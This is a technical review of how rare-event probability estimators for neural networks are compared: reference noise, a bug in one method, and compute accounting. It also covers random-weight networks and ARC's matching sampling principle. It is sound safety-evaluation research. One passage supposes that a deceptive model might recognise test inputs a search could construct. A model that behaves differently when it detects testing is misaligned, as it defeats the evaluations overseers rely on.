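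The importance samplers' losses come from badly wrong positive estimates as well as from zeros. Missing a target gives a loss of about p/ε at α = 2, so the average loss at α = 2 limits how common the missed targets can be. For ITGIS on the four-layer model, this limit means that zeros can account for at most about 450 of its loss of 707 at α = 1.5, and the rest must come from positive estimates. By the same calculation, zeros can't explain all of the loss for either sampler on any of the three models. The fitted correction would have helped with the errors in positive estimates too, since adding b raises very low estimates and an exponent below 1 pulls extreme estimates closer together.

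The bug was in the routine that finds QLD's direction, the shortest vector that makes the target rank first. This vector has to satisfy one inequality for each competing token. The program should have ignored tiny violations caused by rounding, but a sign error made it treat inequalities that were only just satisfied as violated. The shortest vector always lies on the edge of the allowed region, where at least one inequality is only just satisfied, so the program flagged the correct vector as invalid.

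Repairing this flaw changed only QLD's estimates, so the repair can't have pushed the importance samplers' losses into the hundreds or beyond. The flaw may have affected the first study's ranking, though, because QLD was only 0.15 behind MHIS on the one-layer model and 0.24 behind ITGIS on the four-layer model. Parulekar and Liu say the repaired QLD performs better than its published scores, but their tables don't show by how much.

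A table of fitted Itakura–Saito losses for all five methods, with the repaired QLD, is missing. Compiling it would require no new reference probabilities. GA-AMLS might do worse there than its raw scores suggest, because fitting can remove a bias shared by all targets but not errors that vary unpredictably between targets.

### Errors that repeating a run does not reveal

The main results for GA-AMLS come from one run per target. Parulekar and Liu used their repeated runs on 264 targets to check whether luck had affected these results. Of these targets, 240 covered the range of probabilities in ten combinations of model and distribution. The other 24 were targets whose probabilities GA-AMLS had underestimated especially badly.

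Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, and differences between targets accounted for the rest. The standard deviation across targets reached 3.1 powers of ten for GA-AMLS and 1.8 for QLD, though the GA-AMLS figure may be higher partly because some targets were chosen because GA-AMLS underestimated them the most.

Averaging more runs would therefore barely improve either method, and agreement between runs is not evidence of accuracy. A developer who ran GA-AMLS five times on a new target would typically get five answers within about 25% of each other, but all five could be wrong by a factor of 100.

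Some of GA-AMLS's errors come from the distribution that guides its random steps. The method starts from real activations but then moves through a fitted distribution, so even a perfect run would give the target's probability under that distribution instead of under D. The method can also reach activations that no sequence of tokens would produce. QLD has this problem too, because its pairs combine parts of different activations.

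The fitted distribution treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent, although whitening only makes them uncorrelated. GA-AMLS therefore relies on an independence assumption, as QLD does. It models each coordinate with a Student t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails. The tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases. Parulekar and Liu chose five degrees of freedom after tuning on targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Their test on 12 hexadecimal targets covered five, two other values and the normal distribution.

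| Degrees of freedom | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low | Variance of each coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 3 |
| 5 | 8% | 1.67 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.25 |
| Normal distribution | 92% | 1 |

The setting made little difference on the Python inputs ending in a colon or on the English inputs. They conclude that heavy tails are essential for reaching the rare targets on hexadecimal inputs. The last column, which follows from the formula for the distribution, suggests some caution about that conclusion. Their pseudocode keeps the scale of each coordinate at 1, so lowering the degrees of freedom widens the whole distribution as well as its tails, while whitened activations have a variance of 1. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the heavier tails or the greater width prevented the underestimates. The experiment also counts only severe underestimates, so it wouldn't show if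 three degrees of freedom made other estimates much too high.

Another test replaced the independent coordinates with coordinates whose extreme values tend to occur together. The share of severe underestimates on hexadecimal inputs fell from 8% to 0%, which is a change from one of the 12 targets to none. This is only weak evidence that the independence assumption caused the underestimates.

There is better evidence against the other obvious explanation, that the random steps explore too slowly. GA-AMLS accepted close to the intended 57% of steps, even in runs that ended far too low. In the runs examined, an activation's score became nearly unrelated to its earlier value after 9 to 13 of the 900 available steps. These checks cover only the regions that the steps reached, so they can't rule out a separate region that every run missed.

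### Removing the least reliable targets

Parulekar and Liu give the average loss at α = 1.5 for five bands of hit counts. Combining the bands shows how their cutoffs of 20 and 50 reference hits change the averages per target:

| Targets included | One layer: QLD, GA-AMLS | Two layers: QLD, GA-AMLS | Four layers: QLD, GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67, 17 | 53, 40 | 47, 21 |
| At least 20 hits | 45, 17 | 38, 45 | 34, 22 |
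| At least 50 hits | 37, 17 | 31, 51 | 27, 23 |

In the top row, GA-AMLS goes from a near tie to a lead on the two-layer model because every target now counts equally, which reduces the weight of the hexadecimal inputs. Removing the targets with fewer than 20 hits then puts QLD ahead on that model. On the four-layer model, GA-AMLS's lead becomes fairly small.

The targets with the fewest hits have the noisiest references, but they are also the rarest, and QLD overestimates the rarest targets the most. On the one-layer model, QLD's loss rises from 14 for targets with at least 2,000 hits to 139 for those with 5 to 19, while GA-AMLS's loss stays between 13 and 21 across all hit counts. Removing the rarest targets therefore removes QLD's worst errors along with the noise, so a smaller lead for GA-AMLS without them would not show that noisy references had produced the lead.

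Targets with 50 to 199 hits separate the two explanations better. They are still rare, with probabilities of about 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁸, but their references have a relative error of at most about 14%. In this band, GA-AMLS has losses of 16, 21 and 12 on the three models, and QLD has losses of 73, 51 and 45. The selection bias near 10⁻⁹ can't explain GA-AMLS's lead either, because that bias favours methods that overestimate.

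GA-AMLS does worst on the most common targets. For targets with at least 2,000 hits, its loss on the two-layer model is 89, compared with 15 for QLD. Ten million naive samples would measure most of these targets to within 50%, so a developer often wouldn't need either method for them. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS also stays ahead after both cutoffs when the loss gives extra weight to rarer targets. At α = 2, QLD still leads with this weighting, but by less.

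These results support using GA-AMLS over QLD for rare targets when over- and underestimates are equally bad. But GA-AMLS needs roughly 1,000 times as many FLOPs per target as QLD, so the results don't show that it is the better use of compute.

### Whether the first study was a negative result

The Alignment Research Center hoped that methods using a model's internal activations would estimate the probabilities of rare events better than methods that search for examples of them. David Matolcsi, who worked there for a year and contributed to the theory behind the first study, called the paper a negative result for the group's own methods. He described QLD as a very simple method loosely based on an independence assumption, and said it performed worse than the importance sampling baseline.

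Matolcsi doubts that better methods of this kind would work on realistic problems. One example is estimating how likely ChatGPT is to answer a prompt of ten random English words with a response of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you". A response could drift towards that ending in so many ways that Matolcsi sees no way to estimate their total probability.

Another objection concerns the independence assumption. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Treating the properties as independent gives a failure probability of 8 × 10⁻¹², but the real probability could be far higher if untrue prompts also tend to be unkind. That tendency is a fact about the prompts people write, so Matolcsi argues that studying the model can't be expected to reveal it. The Center replies that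 an estimate only has to reflect the correlations the model has learned. Matolcsi considers this reasonable but thinks it means giving up on predicting how often ordinary misbehaviour will occur. The objection doesn't apply to the benchmark, where the input tokens are independent by design.

The result is weak evidence about internals-based methods in general, because QLD uses only the last layer, while the importance samplers use gradients that pass through the whole network. Hilton acknowledged that the line between the two classes is somewhat arbitrary, and said the methods the group hopes to develop would use the intermediate layers much more.

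Alignment Research Center says that more advanced importance samplers, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, might have outperformed ITGIS and MHIS, but that the researchers didn't try them because they were more interested in activation extrapolation. This supports Matolcsi's reading, since QLD lost to fairly simple competitors. The bug in QLD counts against that reading, though by an unknown amount.

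The later study doesn't settle the matter. QLD and GA-AMLS both beat the importance samplers on raw estimates, which shows that working with activations helps when a search finds nothing. But QLD's raw estimates are typically hundreds of times too high on the one-layer model, and GA-AMLS is a sampling method that searches among activations instead of texts. Neither method derives a probability from an understanding of how the network computes its output, which is what the Center wants to do.

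Hilton said that search-based methods were "kind of in the lead" but gave two reasons to keep working on other methods. Search can fail completely, as it does for the hash function, and a deceptive model might recognise any test input that a search could construct.

Developers could also use the estimates in training, by adjusting a model to lower its estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which adversarial training already does. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such inputs, so the Alignment Research Center argues that it could provide new ways to make rare failures rarer. This seems a better reason to keep working on activation extrapolation than its benchmark scores, but the first study only measured how accurate the estimates were.

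ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the broader argument for using a network's structure. If a failure required three independent conditions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶, someone who knew this could estimate the failure's probability of 10⁻¹⁸ from about three million runs. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly its list of weights, that would let an algorithm match random sampling at the same compute without relying on samples. ARC expects such an algorithm to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

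The conjecture is that a suitable explanation exists, which leaves open how to find one. In ARC's stronger version, finding one takes no more than about as much compute as training the network. Hilton said the group had not shown this to be possible for realistic transformers and had gone back to simpler networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to find.

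## What counts as equal compute

Wu and Hilton chose a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per target so that naive sampling would almost never find a hit. With that budget, however, naive sampling has a 48% chance of a hit at p = 10⁻⁵. Its chance averages about 6% over evenly spread targets, so it would find hits for roughly 16 of 256 tokens.

Those hits would give poor estimates, because even one hit in 65,536 runs gives an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is above every target's probability. But they would still show which targets are more common. With the best fitted correction, naive sampling would have an Itakura–Saito loss of about 2.2, compared with 2.4 for the best constant. Wu and Hilton therefore made naive sampling look slightly worse than it is by using the constant to represent it.

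### Costs outside the budget

A count of model calls includes only forward passes through the network. Both importance samplers also need backward passes to compute gradients, which measure how each part of the input affects the output. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) uses the standard approximation that a forward and backward pass together take about three times as many FLOPs as a forward pass alone.

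Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) also has a burn-in period, the early part of its random walk that it discards because the walk has not yet settled. Burn-in raises its total to 1.5 × 2¹⁶ calls. If every call includes a gradient, MHIS uses as much compute as 295,000 naive runs, or 4.5 times the nominal budget. That many naive runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one hit at p = 10⁻⁵.

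This extra compute probably doesn't explain why the importance samplers beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) in Wu and Hilton's study, since QLD still did worse when given more samples.

The budget also excludes the search for good temperature settings. This search is easy to overlook because later researchers can reuse its results, as Parulekar and Liu did with the temperatures that Wu and Hilton had found.

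The largest omission from the compute count is the 2³² runs that produced the reference probabilities, which Wu and Hilton used to correct the estimates before scoring. A developer who did those runs on a new model would already have the probabilities that the estimators are meant to estimate.

### One sample for many targets

Naive sampling can use the same 65,536 runs for all 256 target tokens, because each run shows which token ranked first. QLD can also reuse its sample, since the activations it records do not depend on the target. The importance samplers must be rerun for each token, because they look for inputs that favour that token.

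For 256 tokens, naive sampling and QLD need 2¹⁶ model calls in total, while the importance samplers need 2²⁴, or 16.8 million. With 2²⁴ calls, naive sampling would average about 17 hits at p = 10⁻⁶, for a relative error of 24%. It would get at least one hit for about 62% of evenly spread targets.

Whether this comparison is fairer depends on what the estimates are for. If someone wants the probabilities of many different outputs, naive sampling should be allowed to use the same runs for all of them. A developer worried about one catastrophic behaviour has only one probability to estimate, so the runs can't be shared. Wu and Hilton's 256 tokens mostly serve as repeated trials of this single-target problem, so a separate budget for each token is reasonable. But then QLD's whole sample should also count towards its budget for every token.

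### Compute in FLOPs and seconds

Parulekar and Liu measured the median time and FLOPs per target for four estimators, including Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) and their own splitting method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). These figures are for the two-layer model, with FLOPs converted to naive runs at 3.5 × 10⁸ FLOPs per run.

| Estimator | Seconds per target | FLOPs per target | Equivalent naive runs |
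|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 1.33 | 3.34 × 10¹² | 9,500 |
| ITGIS | 72 | 2.30 × 10¹³ | 65,536 |
| MHIS | 132 | 6.91 × 10¹³ | 197,000 |
| GA-AMLS | 408 | 2.67 × 10¹⁵ | 7.6 million |

The MHIS count is almost exactly three times the ITGIS count because only the MHIS count includes backward passes. The MHIS count also matches 65,536 calls with gradients, so it seems to exclude burn-in. Including burn-in would raise it to about 1.0 × 10¹⁴.

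Parulekar and Liu report that GA-AMLS uses 800 to 1,000 times as many FLOPs per target as QLD and takes 300 to 400 times as long. The two-layer figures agree, with ratios of 799 and 307. They also say that QLD needs one to two orders of magnitude less compute than any of the sampling methods. This is true of the importance samplers when compute is measured in time, but ITGIS uses only seven times as many FLOPs as QLD, not counting its gradients.

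Parulekar and Liu state that the per-target figures exclude the sample of 65,536 activations that QLD and GA-AMLS share across targets. Producing that sample takes about 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs, seven times as many as QLD's work on one target. For a single target, QLD's total is therefore 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs, about the same as the forward passes of ITGIS. Counting the sample, GA-AMLS uses about 100 times as much compute as QLD for that target, instead of 800 times.

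The choice between FLOPs and seconds also makes a large difference. GA-AMLS uses 116 times as many FLOPs as ITGIS but takes less than six times as long, because it performs about 20 times as many FLOPs per second. It applies the same large matrix multiplication to 2,000 activations at once, which suits modern processors. Running time depends on the hardware and the efficiency of the code, while FLOP counts leave out the time a processor spends waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish, so researchers should report both.

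### Naive sampling with the same compute

GA-AMLS uses roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per target, enough for naive sampling to run the two-layer model about 2²³ times. The next table gives calculated losses for naive sampling with this and other amounts of compute, assuming evenly spread targets. The Itakura–Saito losses include the best fitted correction, and the SPB losses include no correction.

| Naive runs | Compute matched | Targets with at least one hit | Itakura–Saito loss after fitting | SPB loss at α = 1.5 |
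|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | nominal budget, one target | 6% | 2.2 | 590 |
| 7.6 million | GA-AMLS, one target | 53% | 0.6 | 66 |
| 16.8 million | nominal budget, 256 separate targets | 62% | 0.4 | 42 |
| 1.9 billion | GA-AMLS, 256 targets | 99% | 0.03 | 0.2 |

Naive sampling is clearly better than the importance samplers for estimating all 256 probabilities. On the two-layer model, the importance samplers had fitted losses of 1.65 and 1.70, and SPB losses of 453 and 443. Naive sampling with the same total number of calls would have a fitted loss of about 0.4 and an SPB loss of about 42.

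The gap is even larger for GA-AMLS. Running it on 256 targets takes almost half as much compute as the 2³² runs used to compute the reference probabilities. With the same compute as GA-AMLS, naive sampling would have a relative error of 23% at p = 10⁻⁸ and 72% at 10⁻⁹. Its average SPB loss would be 0.2, compared with 51 for GA-AMLS.

With only one target, GA-AMLS does slightly better on average, with a loss of 51 against 66 for naive sampling, but which method is better depends on how rare the target is. At p = 10⁻⁶, 7.6 million naive runs give about eight hits and a relative error of 36%, which is much lower than the usual error of GA-AMLS. At p = 10⁻⁸, the same number of runs gets no hits 93% of the time. On this model, GA-AMLS is therefore the better use of compute only for a single event with a probability below roughly 10⁻⁷.

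That threshold will not carry over to larger models, because most of GA-AMLS's compute goes into calculating logits from last-layer activations. Each calculation multiplies a 512-number activation by a matrix with 48,262 columns, which takes about 5 × 10⁷ FLOPs, or a seventh of a full model run. GA-AMLS does this for 2,000 activations at each of 900 steps per round. A target with p = 10⁻⁷ needs about 18 rounds, so it does 32 million calculations in total, which take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the same order of magnitude as the measured figure.

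This computation does not depend on the number of layers. Parulekar and Liu measured it at between 2.7 and 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs for each of the three models, although a full run of the four-layer model takes about three times as much compute as a full run of the one-layer model.

The same calculation for a typical model with 7 billion parameters, 4,096 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of 32,000 gives about 3 × 10⁸ FLOPs for each set of logits. A full run on a 30-token input takes 1,400 times as many. With unchanged settings, GA-AMLS would need as much compute per target as 20,000 to 40,000 model runs, fewer than the 65,536 that produce its shared sample. With that budget, naive sampling would almost never produce a target with p = 10⁻⁷. Compute would no longer be the main objection to GA-AMLS, but nobody has tested whether it would be accurate on such a model.

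### A comparison inside one method

Equal compute is also hard to define when researchers choose between versions of one method. Parulekar and Liu compared ways of moving activations in GA-AMLS. One version took purely random steps, while others used the gradient of the fitted distribution to propose more plausible activations. Parulekar and Liu gave the random version 1,500 steps and the gradient versions 750, to compensate for the extra compute that gradients require.

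This overcompensated, because the gradient comes from a simple formula for the fitted distribution and needs no backward pass through the network. It takes a few thousand FLOPs, compared with 50 million to calculate the logits after each step. A step therefore needs almost the same compute in the random version as in the simplest gradient version, and the random version had nearly twice as much in total. Its best settings still had a median tuning loss 2.1 times as high, so the correct accounting strengthens the evidence for using gradients.

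The tuning itself took a lot of compute. Each trial used 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. At p = 10⁻⁴, GA-AMLS needs about ten rounds, so testing its final settings on 100 such tokens would take around 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, as much as 260 million naive runs of the two-layer model. Anyone who reuses the settings avoids this computation, but a developer who had to tune the method again for a new model would not.

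### Variance multiplied by cost

Simulation theorists have a standard way to combine accuracy and compute. *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators* (Glynn and Whitt, 1992) defines efficiency at a given computational budget as the reciprocal of the expected total cost of obtaining an estimate and acting on it. This definition is hard to apply because researchers can rarely calculate that total for a particular budget.

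When the budget is large, a simpler rule is that an estimator's efficiency is inversely proportional to the variance of an estimate multiplied by the work needed to obtain it. *On the effective dimension and multilevel Monte Carlo* (2021) calls this product the work-normalised variance, and lower values are better. The rule comes from Hammersley and Handscomb, and a later theorem in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators* supports it.

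Let τ be the expected cost of one sample and Z, as before, its contribution to an unbiased estimate. The average of n independent samples has variance Var(Z)/n and costs nτ, so the product is

nτ × Var(Z)/n = τ · Var(Z).

The sample size cancels, because doubling it halves the variance and doubles the cost. Two researchers with different budgets can therefore compare unbiased samplers fairly. For rare events, *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) divides by p² to obtain

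τ · Var(Z)/p²,

which it calls the relative time variance product. Dividing this by δ² gives the compute needed for a relative error of δ.

For naive sampling the product is τ(1 − p)/p, or about τ/p. In the normal-tail example with b = 4.75, Var(Z)/p² is about 980,000 for naive sampling and 5.4 for the shifted sampler. With equal compute per draw, the shifted sampler is about 180,000 times as efficient. If each of its draws took three times as much compute, as a gradient might require, it would still be about 60,000 times as efficient. The compute for backward passes therefore matters little when the reduction in variance is this large, but it can decide a comparison in which one sampler has half the variance of another.

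The cancellation is not quite exact, because the number of samples must be a whole number. *On the effective dimension and multilevel Monte Carlo* shows that the total expected time to reach a variance of ε² lies between (τ + τ · Var(Z)/ε²)/2 and τ + τ · Var(Z)/ε². The extra τ is negligible for a sampler that makes thousands of quick draws. It matters for a method like GA-AMLS, which takes seven minutes per run, when one run is already more precise than necessary.

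### Where the product breaks down

One-off costs stop the sample size from cancelling. If a sampler needs training or tuning that costs F before its first draw, the product becomes

(F + nτ) · Var(Z)/n = τ · Var(Z) + F · Var(Z)/n,

so a small run looks much less efficient than a large one.

Suppose that p = 10⁻⁶ and a sampler has Var(Z)/p² = 100, but needs a million model calls for training. Each later sample takes one call. A relative error of 10% requires 10,000 samples after training, for a total of 1.01 million calls. Naive sampling would need 100 million, so the trained sampler is about 99 times as efficient. For a relative error of 50%, the trained sampler would need 1,000,400 calls and naive sampling 4 million, so the trained sampler would be only about four times as efficient. A reported speed-up is therefore incomplete without the relative error and the number of targets that share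 the training.

Bias is a more serious problem. If a method has a fixed bias B, its mean squared error is B² + Var(Z)/n. Multiplying this by the cost gives

τ · Var(Z) + nτB².

The second term grows with the budget, so the method appears to become less efficient as its estimate improves. Using only the variance is no better, because it rewards a method for reaching the same wrong answer every time. A method that always answers 10⁻⁷ has zero variance and uses no compute, so multiplying its error by its compute gives 0 whether or not the error includes bias, and no real estimator could beat that score.

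On a base-10 logarithmic scale, GA-AMLS has a median standard deviation between runs of at most 0.10 and a standard deviation between targets of at least 0.7. Combining these figures gives a typical error of √(0.7² + 0.1²), or 0.71. If the standard deviation between runs is inversely proportional to the square root of compute, 16 times as much compute would reduce the typical error only to 0.70, and a sixteenth of the compute would raise it to 0.81.

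Measured by the product, the version that uses less compute would be about 12 times as efficient, although its estimates would be slightly worse. The calculation suggests that Parulekar and Liu may have used much more compute than GA-AMLS needed. The savings could be smaller, because taking fewer steps might add bias. In the runs Parulekar and Liu examined, the correlation between an activation's score and its earlier values decayed within tens of steps, so testing far fewer than 900 steps per round seems worthwhile.

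### What to report

Plotting each estimator's error against compute is more informative than scoring it at one budget, because the curves show whether one estimator is better at every budget tested or only at some. If an unbiased sampler has finite variance, ten times as much compute eventually reduces its relative error by a factor of about 3.2. A biased method's curve flattens when bias becomes the main source of error.

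Testing each method at four budgets, each four times the previous one, would usually be enough to show the shape of its curve. Separate curves for different levels of rarity would keep good results at p = 10⁻⁵ from hiding failures at 10⁻⁹. Each graph should also include naive sampling, whose curve can be calculated without new runs because p and the number of samples determine the probability of every possible number of hits.

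The horizontal axis should show total compute, including everything a developer would have to repeat for a new problem. For K targets, that total is

one-off costs + shared costs + K × cost per target.

One-off compute includes tuning and any training that the developer can reuse. Shared compute includes sampling activations for one model and input distribution. Researchers should state the three amounts separately so that readers can calculate the total for their own K. Excluding tuning, QLD's total on the two-layer model is 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs for one target and 8.8 × 10¹⁴ for 256, while the totals for GA-AMLS are 2.7 × 10¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10¹⁷.

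Researchers can reasonably leave out part of the compute if they explain why it is small. *Towards a turnkey approach to unbiased Monte Carlo estimation of smooth functions* (2024) excludes the work of turning samples into an estimate from its work-normalised variance, because it mainly concerns problems in which the samples take a lot of compute. The same reason would justify ignoring QLD's calculations on a very large model, but not those of GA-AMLS on the two-layer model, which take 116 times as much compute as the sample. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* more cautiously counts its smaller operations as well, even though they turn out to be negligible beside its language-model calls.

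For methods that generate whole responses, researchers often count rollouts, or complete responses. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes Logit Path Extrapolation, which estimates how often a model complies with harmful prompts. The method uses a second version of the model that complies much more often, and extrapolates from settings between the two. With 10 rollouts per setting to find a starting point and 100 per setting for the fit, it matches naive sampling while using 28 times fewer rollouts.

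Reporting the search and the fit separately is good practice, but the compute per rollout can vary. If generating a response between the two versions means running both models for every token, a 28-fold saving in rollouts is only about a 14-fold saving in FLOPs. Anyone who doesn't already have the second model also needs compute to produce it once. The comparison matches methods on accuracy using AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups of cases. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so two methods can have the same AUROC even if one gives probabilities ten times too high.

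## Networks with random weights and a contest with metered compute

ARC has made accuracy at equal compute the main goal of its work on estimators. It conjectures that an algorithm using a network's structure can match random sampling at the same compute, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In 2026 ARC tested this on networks with random weights, first in its own experiments and then in a public contest.

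### The matching sampling principle

Suppose a network M turns a random input into a number. The average of N independent runs estimates the mean output with an expected squared error of Var(M)/N. ARC conjectures that every type of network has an estimator that takes the weights and a short explanation of their structure, needs about as much time as N runs, and has a squared error no higher than Var(M)/N. An explanation could contain the answer, so in ARC's full version the network also takes a second random input, called the context. The estimator must be accurate on average over far more contexts than a short explanation could list.

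The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC defines only informally as deducing the answer from the network's structure. For example, suppose a structural explanation of a network with n-bit inputs suggests that its average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs someone tries. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ because the explanation gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those hundred.

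For rare events, matching sampling is a very low standard. If M outputs 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), so the principle requires

(p̂ − p)² ≤ p(1 − p)/N.

An estimate of 0 has a squared error of p², which meets this condition whenever p is at most 1/(N + 1). With 65,536 runs, an estimate of 0 would match sampling on every target in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. So the principle is useful for rare events only if an estimator that matches sampling on all networks does much better on those with a lot of structure, as ARC expects.

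ARC also hoped to prove that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by at least a small margin. Sampling's squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, so the sum of its errors over all N grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean. They regard it as only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, but it removes a possible way to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a formal test.

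Random networks are the natural first case because training has not yet given them any structure to explain. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, where later steps would update the estimator as training changes the weights. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) studies other random problems of this kind, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

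### Passing a distribution through the network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function. (Gabriel Wu, who wrote the language-model study with Hilton, is a different person.) Every layer has n units, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The estimator receives the weights of one network and must estimate the mean of each output.

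Their method, cumulant propagation, carries an approximate description of the distribution of activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. The description consists of cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are 0 for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the distribution of activations is from normal.

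The simplest version can be followed by hand. In the first layer, each unit adds up n inputs multiplied by random weights, which gives a normal variable with mean 0 and variance σ² close to 2. The ReLU function then replaces negative values with 0. For a normal variable with mean 0, the result has

- mean σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.56
- mean square σ²/2 ≈ 1
- variance 1 − 0.56² ≈ 0.68.

Multiplying these means by the next layer's weights gives the means of that layer's units, and the variance of each unit is about 2 × 0.68 = 1.36. The units are no longer exactly normal, but each is a sum of many terms with random weights, so it is close to normal when the layer is wide. The algorithm treats each unit as normal and repeats the calculation.

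More accurate versions also track covariances, third-order cumulants and so on, up to a chosen order K. Wu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. The covariance between two different units shrinks as the width grows, so the algorithm can safely drop its higher powers. A unit's own variance does not shrink, so the algorithm includes adjustments for it. When Wu and colleagues removed these adjustments, the error stopped falling with width.

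At K = 3, the fastest version takes about n³ steps for a squared error of about 1/n³. Sampling would need n³ runs of n² steps each, or n⁵ steps in total, to match that error. When the target error falls between those achieved by two successive values of K, the algorithm has to use the higher K, so its gain over sampling is smaller. The theorem guarantees a gain of order n at every squared error below about 1/n², for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions. Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to ReLU, which is not a polynomial.

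The experiments used ReLU networks of width 256, with reference values estimated from 2³⁴ (17 billion) samples. With four hidden layers, the best versions were more accurate than sampling at compute budgets across seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With eight, the K = 4 versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, while sampling gets no worse with depth.

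These gains are measured in counted FLOPs. The program stores symmetric arrays in full and repeats some calculations, but the researchers excluded the repeated work from their counts. For the main third-order operation, the count is about 39% of the FLOPs actually performed. Cumulant propagation often took longer to run than sampling, which the Alignment Research Center attributes to unoptimised code.

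### Rare events in random networks

For the rare-event experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the width of 256 and the four hidden layers but replaced the last ReLU with a threshold. The event is that z, the value reaching a unit in the last layer, exceeds 3, and p is the fraction of random inputs for which this happens. Each network provides up to 256 events, one for each unit.

The threshold is the same for every unit, but the probabilities differ by orders of magnitude because the units have different means. In very wide networks, z has a standard deviation of about 0.89 within a unit, and the units' means vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If z is roughly normal, a unit with a mean of 0 has p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴, one with a mean of −1 has p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶, and one with a mean of −2 has p ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹.

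Wu and colleagues used 205 random networks and grouped the events into seven bands, each covering a factor of ten in probability. If the reference probabilities came from 2³⁴ samples, as in their other experiments, an event with probability 10⁻⁸ would occur about 172 times, giving a relative error of 8%. That is about half the 15% relative error of the language-model references at the same probability.

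They compared cumulant propagation at K = 3 with four baselines. Three of these used about as many FLOPs as cumulant propagation, enough for N = 5,695 runs of the network:

- naive sampling
- sampling to estimate the mean and variance of z, then reading p off a normal distribution (much like Gaussian Logit Difference)
- sampling to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of z, then applying the last step of cumulant propagation
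- always answering 0.

The score for a band is the root mean squared error divided by the root mean square of the true probabilities. An estimate of 0 therefore always scores 100%, and naive sampling with N samples scores about 1/√(Np) when the true probability is p. Naive sampling scores worse than an estimate of 0 when p is below 1/N, which is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ here.

At probabilities 100 times lower than that, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, naive sampling has an error of around 1,000%, while cumulant propagation's was below 30%. Naive sampling would need 6.3 million runs to reach 30%, about 1,100 times the compute. At p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, it would need only 11 times the compute to reach the same error. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than all four baselines until p fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. Below that, no method did much better than answering 0.

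The theorem can't explain this success. At n = 256 and K = 3, a squared error of around 1/n³ means a typical error of about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times larger than the probabilities in question. A better explanation comes from the last step of the calculation. If the threshold is t standard deviations above the mean of z, and γ is the skewness (the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation), the third-order estimate is

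p̂ = [1 − Φ(t)] + (γ/6)(t² − 1)φ(t),

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The algorithm used in the experiment also carries one number that summarises the fourth-order cumulants.

The correction contains φ(t), so it shrinks almost as fast as p does. At t = 4.75, where the normal tail is 10⁻⁶, a mistake of 0.01 in the skewness changes p̂ by 18% of that tail. At t = 6, where the tail is about 10⁻⁹, the same mistake changes p̂ by 36% of the tail. Making the event a thousand times rarer therefore doubles the mistake's relative effect, but multiplies naive sampling's relative error by 32.

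The same formula shows how the method can fail. At t = 4.75, a skewness of 0.05 nearly doubles the estimate, and a skewness of −0.06 makes it negative. The squared error used in this experiment is defined for negative estimates, but Itakura–Saito loss and squared log error are not.

Two of the baselines help explain the advantage. Adding the third cumulant to a normal fit reduced the error, and calculating the cumulants from the weights worked better than estimating them from samples. But the experiment did not include importance sampling or splitting. An importance sampler like the one Bai and colleagues developed would be an obvious competitor for a piecewise-linear network with normal inputs. The results therefore show a large advantage over naive sampling and simple extrapolation, but not over the best alternatives.

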